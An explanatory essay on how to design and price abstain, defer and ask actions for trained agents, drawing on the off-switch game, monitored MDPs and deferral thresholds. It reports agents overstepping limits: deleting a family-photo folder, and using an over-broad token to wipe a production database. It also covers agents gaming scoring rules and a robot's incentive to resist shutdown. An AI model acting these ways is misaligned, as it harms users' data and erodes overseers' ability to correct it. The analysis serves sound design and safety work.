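# Designing and pricing abstain, defer and ask actions for trained agents

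## What abstaining, deferring and asking mean for a trained agent

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Most such agents have to act at every step, but a designer can also let them abstain (decline to act), defer (hand the decision to someone else) or ask a question first. These options matter most when the agent is unsure what people want from it. They are awkward to train because an agent will use them only as far as the scoring makes them worthwhile.

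Suppose a user tells an office assistant, a language model with access to the user's computer, to tidy the desktop, and the assistant reaches a folder with an uninformative name. The state is all the information the assistant has at that moment, which consists of the request, the list of files and its own earlier steps. An action is something it can do next, such as deleting, archiving or opening the folder. The reward is the number that scores the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. At this folder, the policy might delete with probability 0.7, archive with probability 0.2 and open with probability 0.1.

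Policy-gradient training changes those probabilities by sampling. The assistant runs through the task many times, picking its actions at random according to the current policy. The algorithm then makes the actions from better-than-average runs more likely and the others less likely. This process optimizes only the average reward. An action that the policy never tries is never reinforced, however good it would have been.

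### The three actions

Suppose the assistant cannot tell whether the folder holds rubbish or the only copy of a contract.

If the assistant abstains, it leaves the folder alone and nobody else decides what to do with it. If it defers, the user decides, and the user's choice stands even if the assistant would have chosen differently. If it asks, it requests information, such as whether the accounts department still uses the folder, and then makes the decision itself. The responder is whoever answers or takes over, which can be a human, a stronger model or, often during training, a simulated user.

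The same wording can be either a deferral or a question. "Shall I delete this?" is a deferral if the assistant must follow the reply, and a question if the assistant weighs the reply and may still decide against it.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between deferral and what it calls clarification, in which the agent keeps control. It traces abstention back to classifiers that could decline to label an input at a fixed cost. The decision to defer also depends on the responder's skill. The best policy hands over where the responder would do better than the agent by enough to cover the cost of consulting, which is not necessarily where the agent is most unsure. The paper also notes that timing matters, because an irreversible step such as a deletion removes most of the benefit of handing over later.

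### Why ordinary training leaves them out

A designer who rewards finished tasks might give 1 point if the desktop ends up tidy and 0 if it does not. An assistant then gets 1 for deleting the folder, whether it checked first or guessed correctly. It gets 0 if it leaves the folder alone, or if it stops to message the user and the training environment has no simulated user to reply. If the scoring rule measures only tidiness, the assistant also gets 1 for deleting a folder it should have kept.

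Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common scoring of question answering rewards guessing. They imagine a model that signals its uncertainty correctly and never makes things up, and a second model that is identical except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns none, the second model scores higher. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that such errors begin when a model first learns from a large body of text, and that the scoring explains why the errors survive later training.

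Agents with access to files make the same sort of mistake, with worse consequences. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife's PC* describes how the developer Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise a desktop and lost a folder with 15 years of family photographs. The assistant had run a deletion command on what it took to be a separate, empty folder. The photographs were not in the computer's trash, but Apple's support staff knew a way to restore an earlier backup. At the software company PocketOS, an agent working in a test environment hit a credentials problem, used an access token with far wider permissions than its purpose required, and deleted the company's database along with the backups on the same storage volume. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent later said it had acted on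 unverified assumptions, and the infrastructure had no confirmation step to stop it.

Neither case shows how the developers rewarded these models in training, so neither can prove that the scoring was at fault. The Davidov case does show that an ask action has limits, because an assistant that is confident the folder is empty sees no reason to ask about it.

### Uncertainty about the reward

The assistant may be unsure about a fact, such as what the folder contains. It may also be unsure whether the user cares more about having a clean desktop or about never losing anything. The second kind is reward uncertainty, in which the agent does not know which reward function is right.

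The assistant believes there is a 90 per cent chance that deleting the folder is worth +1 to the user and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −5. Leaving the folder is worth 0. The average value of deleting is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so an agent that maximises the average deletes, just as it would if it were certain that deletion was worth 0.4. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats it as well known that, in general, an agent with no way of learning more can replace its uncertainty about the reward with the average and lose nothing. Once the agent can consult somebody, being uncertain and being certain of the average can call for different actions.

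A designer needs a way to measure this uncertainty. In training from human feedback, the score usually comes from a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of outputs to predict which one they would prefer. A single network gives one score, with no indication of how far to trust it. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) criticised earlier work for relying on such single scores and explored an ensemble of several reward models, each given a new randomly initialised final layer and trained on human comparisons. Where the models' scores differ, the designer treats the reward as uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common approach, with uncertainty measured by the variance across the models' scores and different random seeds as the simplest way to make the models differ.

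The disagreement is large enough to be useful. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports on ten reward models trained under identical conditions. The median variance of their scores for the better of two responses ranged from 3.81 on ordinary chat to 5.14 on safety prompts, and the models agreed closely on some inputs but differed widely on others. Part of that spread is harmless, since one model may score everything two points higher than another. The paper therefore also compares the gap between the better and the worse response, which such offsets cannot affect. The models still disagreed about the gap, though much less on reasoning problems. The gap is what matters for the folder, where the question is whether the members disagree about which is better, deleting it or leaving it.

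Agreement among the models in an ensemble is a less reliable signal than disagreement. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten models that share one partly trained network and differ only in small output layers on top, which reduces the compute the ensemble needs. Because the models share their data and most of their parameters, all ten can be confidently wrong about the same folder.

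### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a robot would let a human switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Their game has one robot, one human and one proposed action. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, which only the human knows. It can take the action at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Waiting is a deferral in the vocabulary above, because the human's choice takes effect.

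Call the action's true utility U, and let π(U) be the probability that the human allows it. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is not negative. Δ is then never below zero, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks both that the action might help and that it might harm. With the folder, deleting at once is worth 0.4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.9, because the user approves the harmless deletion and blocks the costly one. The gain of 0.5 is precisely the harm avoided, a 10 per cent chance of losing 5.

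The gain shrinks as the robot grows surer, and a human who makes mistakes can turn it into a loss. Here is the folder again, with users who give the wrong reply a fixed share of the time:

| Chance that deleting is harmless | Delete at once | Wait, user never errs | Wait, user errs 10% of the time | Wait, user errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
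| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A user who errs one time in ten is well worth consulting at 90 per cent confidence and no longer worth consulting at 99. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model of error, in which mistakes become rarer as more hangs on the decision. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², their result is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

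The first term multiplies the robot's uncertainty by how strongly the human's approval responds to the true utility (π′ is the slope of π). In the second term, C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and the term measures how much utility would be lost if the overruling were random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach.

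In the simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so a designer should not necessarily make it as unsure as possible. Extra doubt strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

The theorem also assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one of their examples, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new. The four combinations are equally likely. Matching code gains 3 on the old system and 5 on the new. Old code on the new system fails gracefully and loses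 1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer and loses 5. If the assistant always waits for approval, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 7/4. It can therefore be best to consult even a perfectly rational user only some of the time. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which a better-informed human leads the best assistant to defer less.

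In the original game, the robot consults the human only once, and doing so doesn't burden the human. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would rarely do anything unwelcome, but it would be useless. If each consultation burdens the human, the best robot sometimes acts on an uncertain guess. This departs from the strict guarantee, but they think it may well be more desirable, as long as the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated.

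### The design problem

The robot in the game calculates the benefit of waiting from its beliefs. A policy trained on average reward does no such calculation unless training has rewarded it, and training gives the policy no reason to defer, ask or abstain unless several conditions hold. The action has to be available, and the policy has to try it during training. The reward has to reflect the action's benefit, so a wrong deletion must score worse than a right one, and a person or simulation must be there to reply. The penalty for using the action also has to be set sensibly.

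Here, the cost of a question is the time, attention or money it takes from the responder, while the price of an action is the amount the designer subtracts from the agent's objective each time the agent uses it. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest version of such a price. The agent sees its reward only if it accepts a fixed price, and it tries to maximise total reward minus the total price. If the price is zero, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. If the price is very high, the best plan may be never to observe the reward and to keep taking whichever action seemed best at the start.

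The folder example works in the same way. If the user never errs, consulting them gains 0.5 when the assistant is 90 per cent confident and 0.05 when it is 99 per cent confident. This gain is called the value of information, and the assistant consults only when it exceeds the price of asking. The price therefore sets a break-even level of confidence, above which the assistant acts without asking. At a price of 0.1, it consults in the first case and deletes the folder in the second. At a price of zero it would consult in both cases, and at 0.6 in neither.

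Even when the action exists and has a set reward or penalty, training can fail because the agent always uses it, never uses it, or exploits it for reward.

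## Specifying what the action does

Before pricing an action, a designer has to decide what the agent gets from it. "Ask the user" could mean that the office assistant receives a score for what it has just done, a suggestion about what to do next, or a fact about the folder. It could also mean that the user takes over. These responses differ in how useful they are to the assistant and in what they require of the user, so a price that suits one can be badly wrong for another.

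### What comes back

A reward measures how good an assistant's action was, and the assistant can apply what it learns to similar cases. If it scores well for deleting an old installer, it can treat the next hundred installers the same way. But the score arrives after the action, which is too late if the assistant has deleted a folder that held the only copy of a contract.

A recommended action, such as "archive it", arrives in time and takes the user only a couple of words. But it doesn't include a reason, so the assistant may have to ask again at the next folder. A fact, such as "accounts stopped using that in March", may settle several decisions at once if the assistant already knows what the user would want given that fact. If the assistant is unsure whether the user cares more about tidiness or safety, it has to ask about that instead.

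A takeover demands the least understanding from the assistant and usually the most time from the user. The designer must also fix how long it lasts, which could be one step, one folder or the rest of the task. (In the benchmark YRC-Bench, control can pass back and forth throughout.)

If the designer doesn't specify precisely what an action does, the training environment will determine it by accident. For example, if the simulated user answers every question with a full set of instructions but real users mostly type "yes", the assistant will learn to expect more information from a question than real users give, and it will ask too often.

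### When the answer is a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the agent sees its reward after every action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its example is a household robot whose owner is sometimes out. If the robot spills water while the owner is away, nobody scolds it, but the spill is just as bad.

They therefore split the problem in two. The environment has its own states, actions and reward, written rᴱ. The monitor, which is whatever decides when the robot sees that reward, has states, actions and a reward of its own, written rᴹ. A monitor state might be "owner at home", and a monitor action might be asking for feedback. At each step the agent chooses one action of each kind. The monitor then shows it either an environment reward or the symbol ⊥, which means that the agent observed no reward. The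 agent's goal is to maximise

Σ γᵗ⁻¹(rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The sum includes every environment reward, seen or unseen. When rᴹ is negative, its size is the price of observing.

This covers more cases than the active reinforcement learning described earlier, in which the agent can always observe its reward by accepting a penalty. Here, the monitor can be out of reach, switched off or broken.

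*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which an agent stands in a corridor with a small coin close by on the left and a large coin far away on the right. Pressing a button turns monitoring on, and the agent then receives a penalty on every step but can see what a coin is worth. With monitoring off, it still receives the coin's value but observes only ⊥.

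Suppose the small coin is one step away and worth 1, and the large coin is five steps away and worth 10. Monitoring subtracts 1 from the agent's reward on each of those five steps, and γ is 0.99. The agent explores by optimism, a common method in which it assumes anything untested is excellent until experience shows otherwise. It starts by assuming that each coin is worth 20.

| Plan | Value the agent expects | True value | What it sees at the coin |
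|---|---|---|---|
| Small coin, monitoring off | 20.0 | 1.0 | ⊥ |
| Large coin, monitoring off | 19.2 | 9.6 | ⊥ |
| Large coin, monitoring on | 14.3 | 4.7 | 10 |

The best policy is to fetch the large coin with monitoring off. The optimistic agent fetches the small one forever because it never sees the reward that would lower its estimate. Of these plans, only the one that looks worst would give it new information. Parisi and colleagues avoid this problem by regularly sending the agent to the state-action pair it has tried least, even if that pair looks poor, and doing so less often as the agent gains experience. They prove that this method converges to the best policy if every reward is observable somewhere.

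A trained agent that never asks may be behaving correctly if the answer stays the same once learned, as a coin's value does, because observing it again is a waste. If the answer is new each time, as with the contents of a new folder, an ask rate of zero would probably be a failure. A designer has to know which kind of answer the action returns before interpreting how often the agent uses it.

The designer also has to specify how training treats ⊥. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) trained a simulated robot to look after eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot gained 1 for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one, and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. On any step, it could give up 0.2 to see its reward.

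One version of the robot counted ⊥ as zero and ended up asking all the time, because watering a dry plant seemed to be worth 0 unobserved and 0.8 observed, when the true values were 1 and 0.8. A second version discarded the unobserved steps. It kept asking whenever it watered a plant, because it had only learned the value of watering while observed. A third version trained a separate network on the observed steps to predict rewards, and used the predictions to fill in the missing ones. It soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible score.

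Treating silence as zero can also hide harm, because overwatering then appears harmless when nobody is watching. A training script that replaces missing user feedback with zero has the same problem.

### When the answer is a recommendation

*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) adds an ask action that returns a suggested action from a suggester whose reliability the agent does not know. The problems are partially observable: the agent cannot see the whole state, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every observation. The agent treats a suggestion as another observation, so if the suggester recommends going east, states in which east is a good move become more probable.

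The size of the increase in probability depends on the suggester's reliability, which Asmar and Kochenderfer represent by a number λ. In state s, the suggester recommends action a with probability proportional to exp(λ·Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking a in s. If three actions have values 5, 4 and 3, a suggester with λ = 0 picks at random, one with λ = 1 picks them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and one with λ = 5 almost always picks the best.

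The agent begins with a probability for each of five possible values of λ (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10) and revises these by Bayes' rule. Suppose it is certain of the state and considers λ = 0 and λ = 1 equally likely. The probability of λ = 1 then rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the suggester recommends the best action, and falls to 21 per cent if it recommends the worst. Usually the agent is unsure of the state too, so an odd suggestion may mean either that the suggester is poor or that the agent has misread the situation, and the agent revises its beliefs about both. A variant for suggesters who tire or improve assumes a 5 per cent chance at each step that λ has changed.

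Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the action on two standard problems. In RockSample, a rover decides which rocks to collect, and nothing changes while it asks. In Tag, the agent chases an opponent that keeps moving while the agent asks, so asking loses time even when it carries no penalty. Designers who freeze the simulation while the agent waits will train it to ignore that lost time. An office assistant may be waiting for a reply while a deadline passes or a colleague edits the files, so it may need a way to carry on with other work or withdraw the question.

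The Tag results below compare an agent that learned λ with one that assumed λ was 5. Rewards are per trial, and an agent that never asked scored −10.77.

| True λ | Assumes λ = 5: questions | Assumes λ = 5: reward | Learns λ: questions | Learns λ: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 21.57 | −15.01 | 0.33 | −11.28 |
| 1 | 9.17 | −11.74 | 5.29 | −11.01 |
| 5 | 3.53 | −7.34 | 3.22 | −7.36 |
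| 10 | 3.19 | −7.05 | 3.01 | −7.06 |

Learning the suggester's reliability reduced performance slightly when the suggester was poor and hardly at all when it was good. The agent that trusted a random suggester asked more than 21 questions a trial and did far worse than if it had asked none.

The results were different in RockSample, where each question carried a penalty of 1. The agents that learned λ never asked, even when the suggester was close to perfect. An agent that assumed λ = 5 asked that suggester 2.65 questions a trial and scored 11.8, against 10.2 without suggestions. Asmar and Kochenderfer call the restraint rational, and it may well be, given the agents' starting beliefs. It is also the corridor problem again, because an agent that never asks cannot find out that the answers are good. A designer who has evidence about the responder's quality should build it into the agent's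 starting belief.

A larger obstacle arises when the agent is unsure what people want, because the method assumes that agent and suggester share one known objective. It first solves the problem without the ask action to obtain the Q values, then assumes that the suggester ranks actions by those values. If the agent does not know the user's objective, a third explanation for an odd suggestion is that the user wants something else. The designer would have to add the possible reward functions to the hidden state alongside λ, and the agent would need enough evidence to tell a careless user from one with unusual priorities.

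### Whether the answer binds the agent

In another Tag test, the agent received suggestions at every step without asking. With a suggester at λ = 1, an agent that did not account for the suggester's reliability scored −13.7, worse than the −10.7 it would have scored with no suggestions. The agent that learned λ scored −8.0 with suggestions of the same quality. These results are a good reason to let an agent weigh an answer before using it.

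*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard deferral treats paying for an expert's answer and adopting it as a single action, so the answer is worth only as much as its raw accuracy. The paper's example is a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 3 degrees too high and, with that bias removed, have a mean squared error of 1. The agent's own forecasts have a mean squared error of 4, and a consultation costs 1. If the agent adopts the answer unchanged, its total loss is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, which is worse than 4, so it should not ask. If it subtracts the 3 degrees first, the total is 1 + 1 = 2, so it should ask.

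Their method separates the two choices. If h is the agent's own prediction and M the expert's answer, the agent finally predicts

M + Δ(M − h),

where Δ is a correction function that the agent learns from past purchases and fixes before it sees the new answer. One difficulty is that early corrections are bad, which makes a useful expert look useless. If the agent then stops buying, it never improves the correction. Montreuil and colleagues therefore add a bonus for querying experts whose corrected answers might still prove accurate.

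The experiments compared the method with seven methods that use answers unchanged, on one synthetic data stream and three based on temperature or weather records. It had the lowest cost, including fees, on all four, beating the best competitor by about 7 per cent on weather data from Jena and by 2 to 3 per cent or slightly less on the others. When the Jena fee was raised in stages to fifty times its base level, the share of rounds with a query fell from 96 to 0.1 per cent, as it should when an action is priced.

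These forecasters saw the true temperature after every round, whether or not they had asked for an answer, and asking could not change the weather. An office assistant lacks this advantage. If it overrules its user about a folder, it may never learn which of them was right.

Some answers should be binding in any case. A user who replies "no" to "Shall I delete this?" is exercising authority over the files. An assistant that treats the refusal as a noisy measurement to correct has removed the protection that the off-switch game was about. Deferring and asking should therefore be separate actions, and software should enforce the user's reply to a deferral. If one action serves both purposes, the user may believe they have made the decision while the assistant treats the reply as advice.

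### Endings, repeats and absent responders

Abstaining can end the whole episode or skip only one decision. Ending the episode prevents further damage and makes scoring simple, but one doubtful folder then stops the assistant from tidying the other thirty. Skipping lets the assistant continue with the rest of the task, but the designer must make sure it doesn't keep returning to the same folder until it runs out of time.

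An agent can also use an action that ends the episode to escape penalties. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and finishing the task gives a reward of 1. On a twenty-step task, even an assistant that always succeeds gets a total of −1, so it does better to abstain at once and get 0. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling describe a similar effect in a version of their corridor where the empty cells carry penalties and the optimistic agent takes the small coin because that ends the penalties sooner.

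The specification also needs a rule for repeated questions. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's model, each suggestion is an independent random draw, so asking twice in the same state gives more information than asking once. But a person who has misunderstood the question will probably give the same wrong answer again. An agent trained on a simulated user with independent errors can therefore learn to ask people repeatedly for very little benefit. Asmar and Kochenderfer also describe a hard cap, in which a counter falls by one with each question and the agent can no longer ask once it reaches zero. The agent can see the counter, so it can save its questions for when they matter. With one question allowed per trial, the gains in Tag were modest.

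Responders are sometimes unavailable, and some questions may never get an answer. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that the task stays the same when a human supervisor leaves, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. Their algorithm assumes the worst possible value for rewards that the agent can never observe. The agent therefore chooses a path to gold over a path whose outcome it can never see, even if the second path leads to treasure. Pessimism alone would also make the agent avoid outcomes that are merely hard to observe, so a second process makes it try those often enough first.

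Guessing from similar cases is less cautious and often works. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling confined monitoring to one half of the room, the plant robot also watered the plants in the other half properly. They then put cacti in the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus lost 1 point, but the robot never saw the loss and watered the cacti about as often as the plants. In a further test with unfamiliar plants, they trained 500 reward models and optimised the policy against the more pessimistic ones. This cut watering to about a fifth for the unfamiliar type that a robot trained with a single reward model watered most. An assistant whose user has gone home must also choose between guessing and caution, so its designers should define "no reply" as a possible result of the action and state a fallback, such as leaving the folder alone.

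### Tokens, tool calls and free text

In a grid world, asking is one of a short list of moves. A language model produces text, so the designer has to decide which text counts as asking.

The first option is a designated token, a reserved symbol in the model's vocabulary. Lin and colleagues describe two related methods. Self-RAG trains a model to produce special tokens that indicate, among other things, whether it needs to retrieve a document. R-Tuning appends "sure" or "unsure" to the training answers, depending on whether the original model got the question right. Because the R-Tuning tag comes after the answer, it works as an abstain action only if software withholds the answers marked "unsure".

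A token is easy to count, and the designer can read the model's probability of producing it even when the model does not produce it. There is also theoretical support for using a token in one-off classification. Lin and colleagues report that common ways of training a confidence-based deferral rule can miss the best policy even with unlimited data, and that adding deferral as an extra class is a way to avoid this. But a bare token carries no content, so it is enough for "I abstain" or "you decide", while a question needs text after it. A newly added token also starts with no meaning to the model, so the model usually needs some demonstrations of its use before reinforcement learning can improve it.

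The second option is a tool call, a structured request that outside software carries out. A call to a tool named ask_human, for example, can have separate fields for the type of request, the question and the possible answers. The software can log each call, limit the number of calls, block a deletion until a person approves it, and return "unavailable" when nobody is there to answer.

The third is free text, in which the model writes to the user. This needs no new mechanism and suits conversation, but a person or program has to judge which messages are questions. "I'll archive this unless you object" requests permission without a question mark, and "Why not start with the downloads?" may not be a request at all. If a classifier misses a fifth of the questions, a nominal price of 0.1 per question becomes 0.08 on average. The price is zero for any phrasing that the classifier always misses,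 so training will favour that phrasing.

| | Designated token | Tool call | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting uses | Exact | Exact for calls, though one call may hold several questions | Depends on a classifier or a human reader |
| Carrying a question | Needs text after the token | Yes, in separate fields | Yes |
| Enforcing a binding answer | Needs extra software | The tool can do it | Difficult |
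| Best suited to | Abstaining, simple deferral | Asking, deferring, permissions | Conversation where exact pricing is unimportant |

None of the studies above compared all three, so this ranking is based on how the mechanisms work. A designer can reliably price only tokens and tool calls, and for an agent that acts on files, the tool call is usually the better choice. It works best if the simulated user replies only through the tool, because the agent then gains nothing in training from asking questions in ordinary text.

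Even with an exact count of calls, the designer still has to choose what to charge for. A flat price per call gives the assistant a reason to pack five questions into one message, which takes more of the user's time than a single question does. Charging per question, or by the length of the reply the user has to write, reflects that time more closely. The designer should also decide whether to charge for a call that is malformed or that nobody answers.

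## Setting a fixed price

Once software can count an agent's questions, the designer has to decide how much to deduct from the score for each one. The simplest choice is a fixed price, which is the same deduction for every question. Prices that vary from case to case build on the same arithmetic. Since the price determines the break-even level of confidence, a designer can also choose that level first and calculate the price from it.

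### The break-even threshold

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time and a wrong action takes twenty minutes to put right. Call the cost of a question 1 and the cost of an error 10. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone costs 10(1 − p) on average. Asking costs 1, provided that the user always answers correctly and the agent follows the answer. Acting is cheaper when

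10(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.9.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the general version for an agent that either carries out its own decision or hands it to a human. If the human's labour costs c and an error costs L, the only confidence threshold that minimises the expected cost is 1 − c/L. When an error costs four times as much as a handover, the agent should act if its confidence is above 75 per cent.

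Real users make mistakes too. With a user who is right 95 per cent of the time, consulting costs 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5. The agent should then act when 10(1 − p) < 1.5, so the threshold falls to 0.85. For a responder who is right with probability r, the threshold is

r − c/L.

Rearranged, this gives L(r − τ) as the price that produces a chosen threshold τ. If the designer wants an agent that is less than 90 per cent sure to consult a user who is right 95 per cent of the time, the price should be 0.5, not 1. If the user is right only 85 per cent of the time, the price is −0.5, which means rewarding the agent for asking even when it is more likely than the user to be right.

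The agent compares this threshold with its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. An agent whose estimate is 10 points too high acts once its true chance of being right reaches 80 per cent. At that point, errors cost 2 on average, while asking would cost 1. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias, whether the estimate is too high or too low. A designer could cancel a constant bias by adjusting the price, but they found that both the bias and the thresholds language models used in practice varied with the model and the task.

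The formula also treats each decision separately, which causes problems in longer tasks. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave language models household tasks in a text-based simulator and let them get help at any step, for example from a stronger model. They first tried calling for help whenever the estimated chance of success fell below a threshold. Help raised the chance, but it soon fell below the threshold again after the weaker model took back over. In one example, the task failed because of this repeated switching but succeeded when help came at random steps.

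Min and colleagues therefore count later requests as well. At a price of c per request, asking is worthwhile if

c < Δp/ΔM,

where Δp is the amount by which asking now raises the chance of finishing the task, and ΔM is the number of extra requests it leads to in total. Suppose help raises the chance from 60 to 80 per cent. If the agent then needs no more help, it should ask at any price below 0.2. If it needs a second request to keep that gain, the limit is 0.1.

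### Chow's rule for abstaining

An agent that abstains gets no answer, so the calculation changes. A common scoring rule gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The expected score for answering is then

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ,

which is above zero when p > λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's threshold, after the author of two papers from 1957 and 1970 that began the formal study of classifiers with an option to abstain. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, use λ = 4.5, for which the threshold is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. It describes the best policy under the rule. Che and colleagues show that training on the rule can instead push a model towards abstaining on everything.

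Abstaining scores 0, but its price here is 1 because a correct answer would have earned 1. A wrong answer scores 1 + λ less than a correct one. Putting these two losses into the break-even formula gives 1 − 1/(1 + λ), which is Chow's threshold again. With λ = 9, the threshold is 0.9, as in the example of the two-minute question.

If the designer also subtracts a charge a for abstaining, the threshold becomes (λ − a)/(1 + λ). A reward for abstaining works like a negative charge. At λ = 4.5, the results are:

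| Score for abstaining | Answer when p is above |
|---|---|
| +1 | 1.00 (never worth answering) |
| +0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.82 |
| −0.5 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.64 |
| −4.5 | 0 (always answer) |

Raising or lowering the score for abstaining by half a point moves the threshold by 9 percentage points, and by more if the penalty for errors is milder. *TIAR* (2026) discusses a rule that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which puts the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are. Raising the score for abstaining to 0.5 under that rule would raise the threshold to 0.75.

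Sometimes abstaining is the correct response. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) studies agents that turn clinical questions into database queries. Some questions have no answer in the database, and declining them earns +1. If the chance that a question is unanswerable is ε, abstaining earns ε on average and the threshold for answering rises to (λ + ε)/(1 + λ). With λ = 4 and a 10 per cent chance that the question is unanswerable, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.82. In the paper's tests ε was small, and the correction changed no score by more than 0.01. With the same λ, the threshold would be 0.9 in an environment where half the requests are impossible.

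### The useful range of prices

A price can be too low or too high to have any effect on when the agent asks. Take the folder again, where a harmless deletion gains 1 and a harmful one loses 5, and let c be the price of consulting a user who never errs. If p is the chance that deletion is harmless, the three options are worth:

- p − 5(1 − p) for deleting;
- 0 for leaving the folder alone;
- p − c for consulting.

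Consulting is better than leaving the folder alone when p > c, and better than deleting it when p < 1 − c/5. The assistant therefore abstains when p is below c, consults when p is between c and 1 − c/5, and deletes when p is above 1 − c/5.

| Price | Consult when the chance that deleting is harmless is |
|---|---|
| 0 | anything short of certainty |
| 0.1 | 10% to 98% |
| 0.3 | 30% to 94% |
| 0.6 | 60% to 88% |
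| 0.8 | 80% to 84% |
| above 0.83 | never |

The two thresholds meet at p = 5/6, where deleting and leaving are equally good and an answer has its highest value, 0.83. If the price is above 0.83, the best policy never consults.

The usable range of prices is often narrower, because it depends on the cases the agent meets. If the assistant is between 95 and 99 per cent sure about nearly every folder, an answer is worth between 0.05 and 0.25, so at a price of 0.3 the assistant would almost never ask. Before training, a designer can estimate the value of an answer in a sample of cases and choose a price within the range of those estimates.

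In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), a language model agent with no penalty for asking questions asked 4.65 per task, of which 2.39 were good by the study's standard. With a penalty of 0.1 for questions that took the user moderate effort and 0.5 for those that took a lot, it asked 0.81 per task, of which 0.72 were good. The share of good questions rose from 51 to about 90 per cent, but their number fell by about 70 per cent. Adding a bonus of 0.05 for good interactions raised the number of good questions to 1.02 per task. A designer who tracks only the share of good questions would miss this loss and might set the price too high.

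An agent does not always ask constantly when the price of asking is zero. Consulting a user who is less reliable than the agent is still not worthwhile. If an answer would add nothing, asking and not asking are equally good, and whether the agent asks may depend on its habits from earlier training.

### The price in the task's own units

A price of 0.1 is large in a game where an episode earns 1 point and trivial where it earns 1,000. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, deal with this in YRC-Bench, where an agent chooses at every step whether to act or hand control to an expert. They run the expert by itself, divide its average score per episode by the average number of steps, and call the result R̄. Each step under the expert's control then costs

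α·R̄,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user of the benchmark chooses. If the expert scores 10 points in 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2, and at α = 0.5 each step of help costs 0.1. At α = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task pays 50 × 0.2 = 10 points for a score of 10, so it ends with about zero.

This makes one value of α mean roughly the same thing in very different tasks. It also charges the same for every step, although help can be worth much more at some moments than at others. If the agent is stuck at a locked door that the expert can open in one step, that step may be worth nearly the whole 10 points but still cost no more than 0.2.

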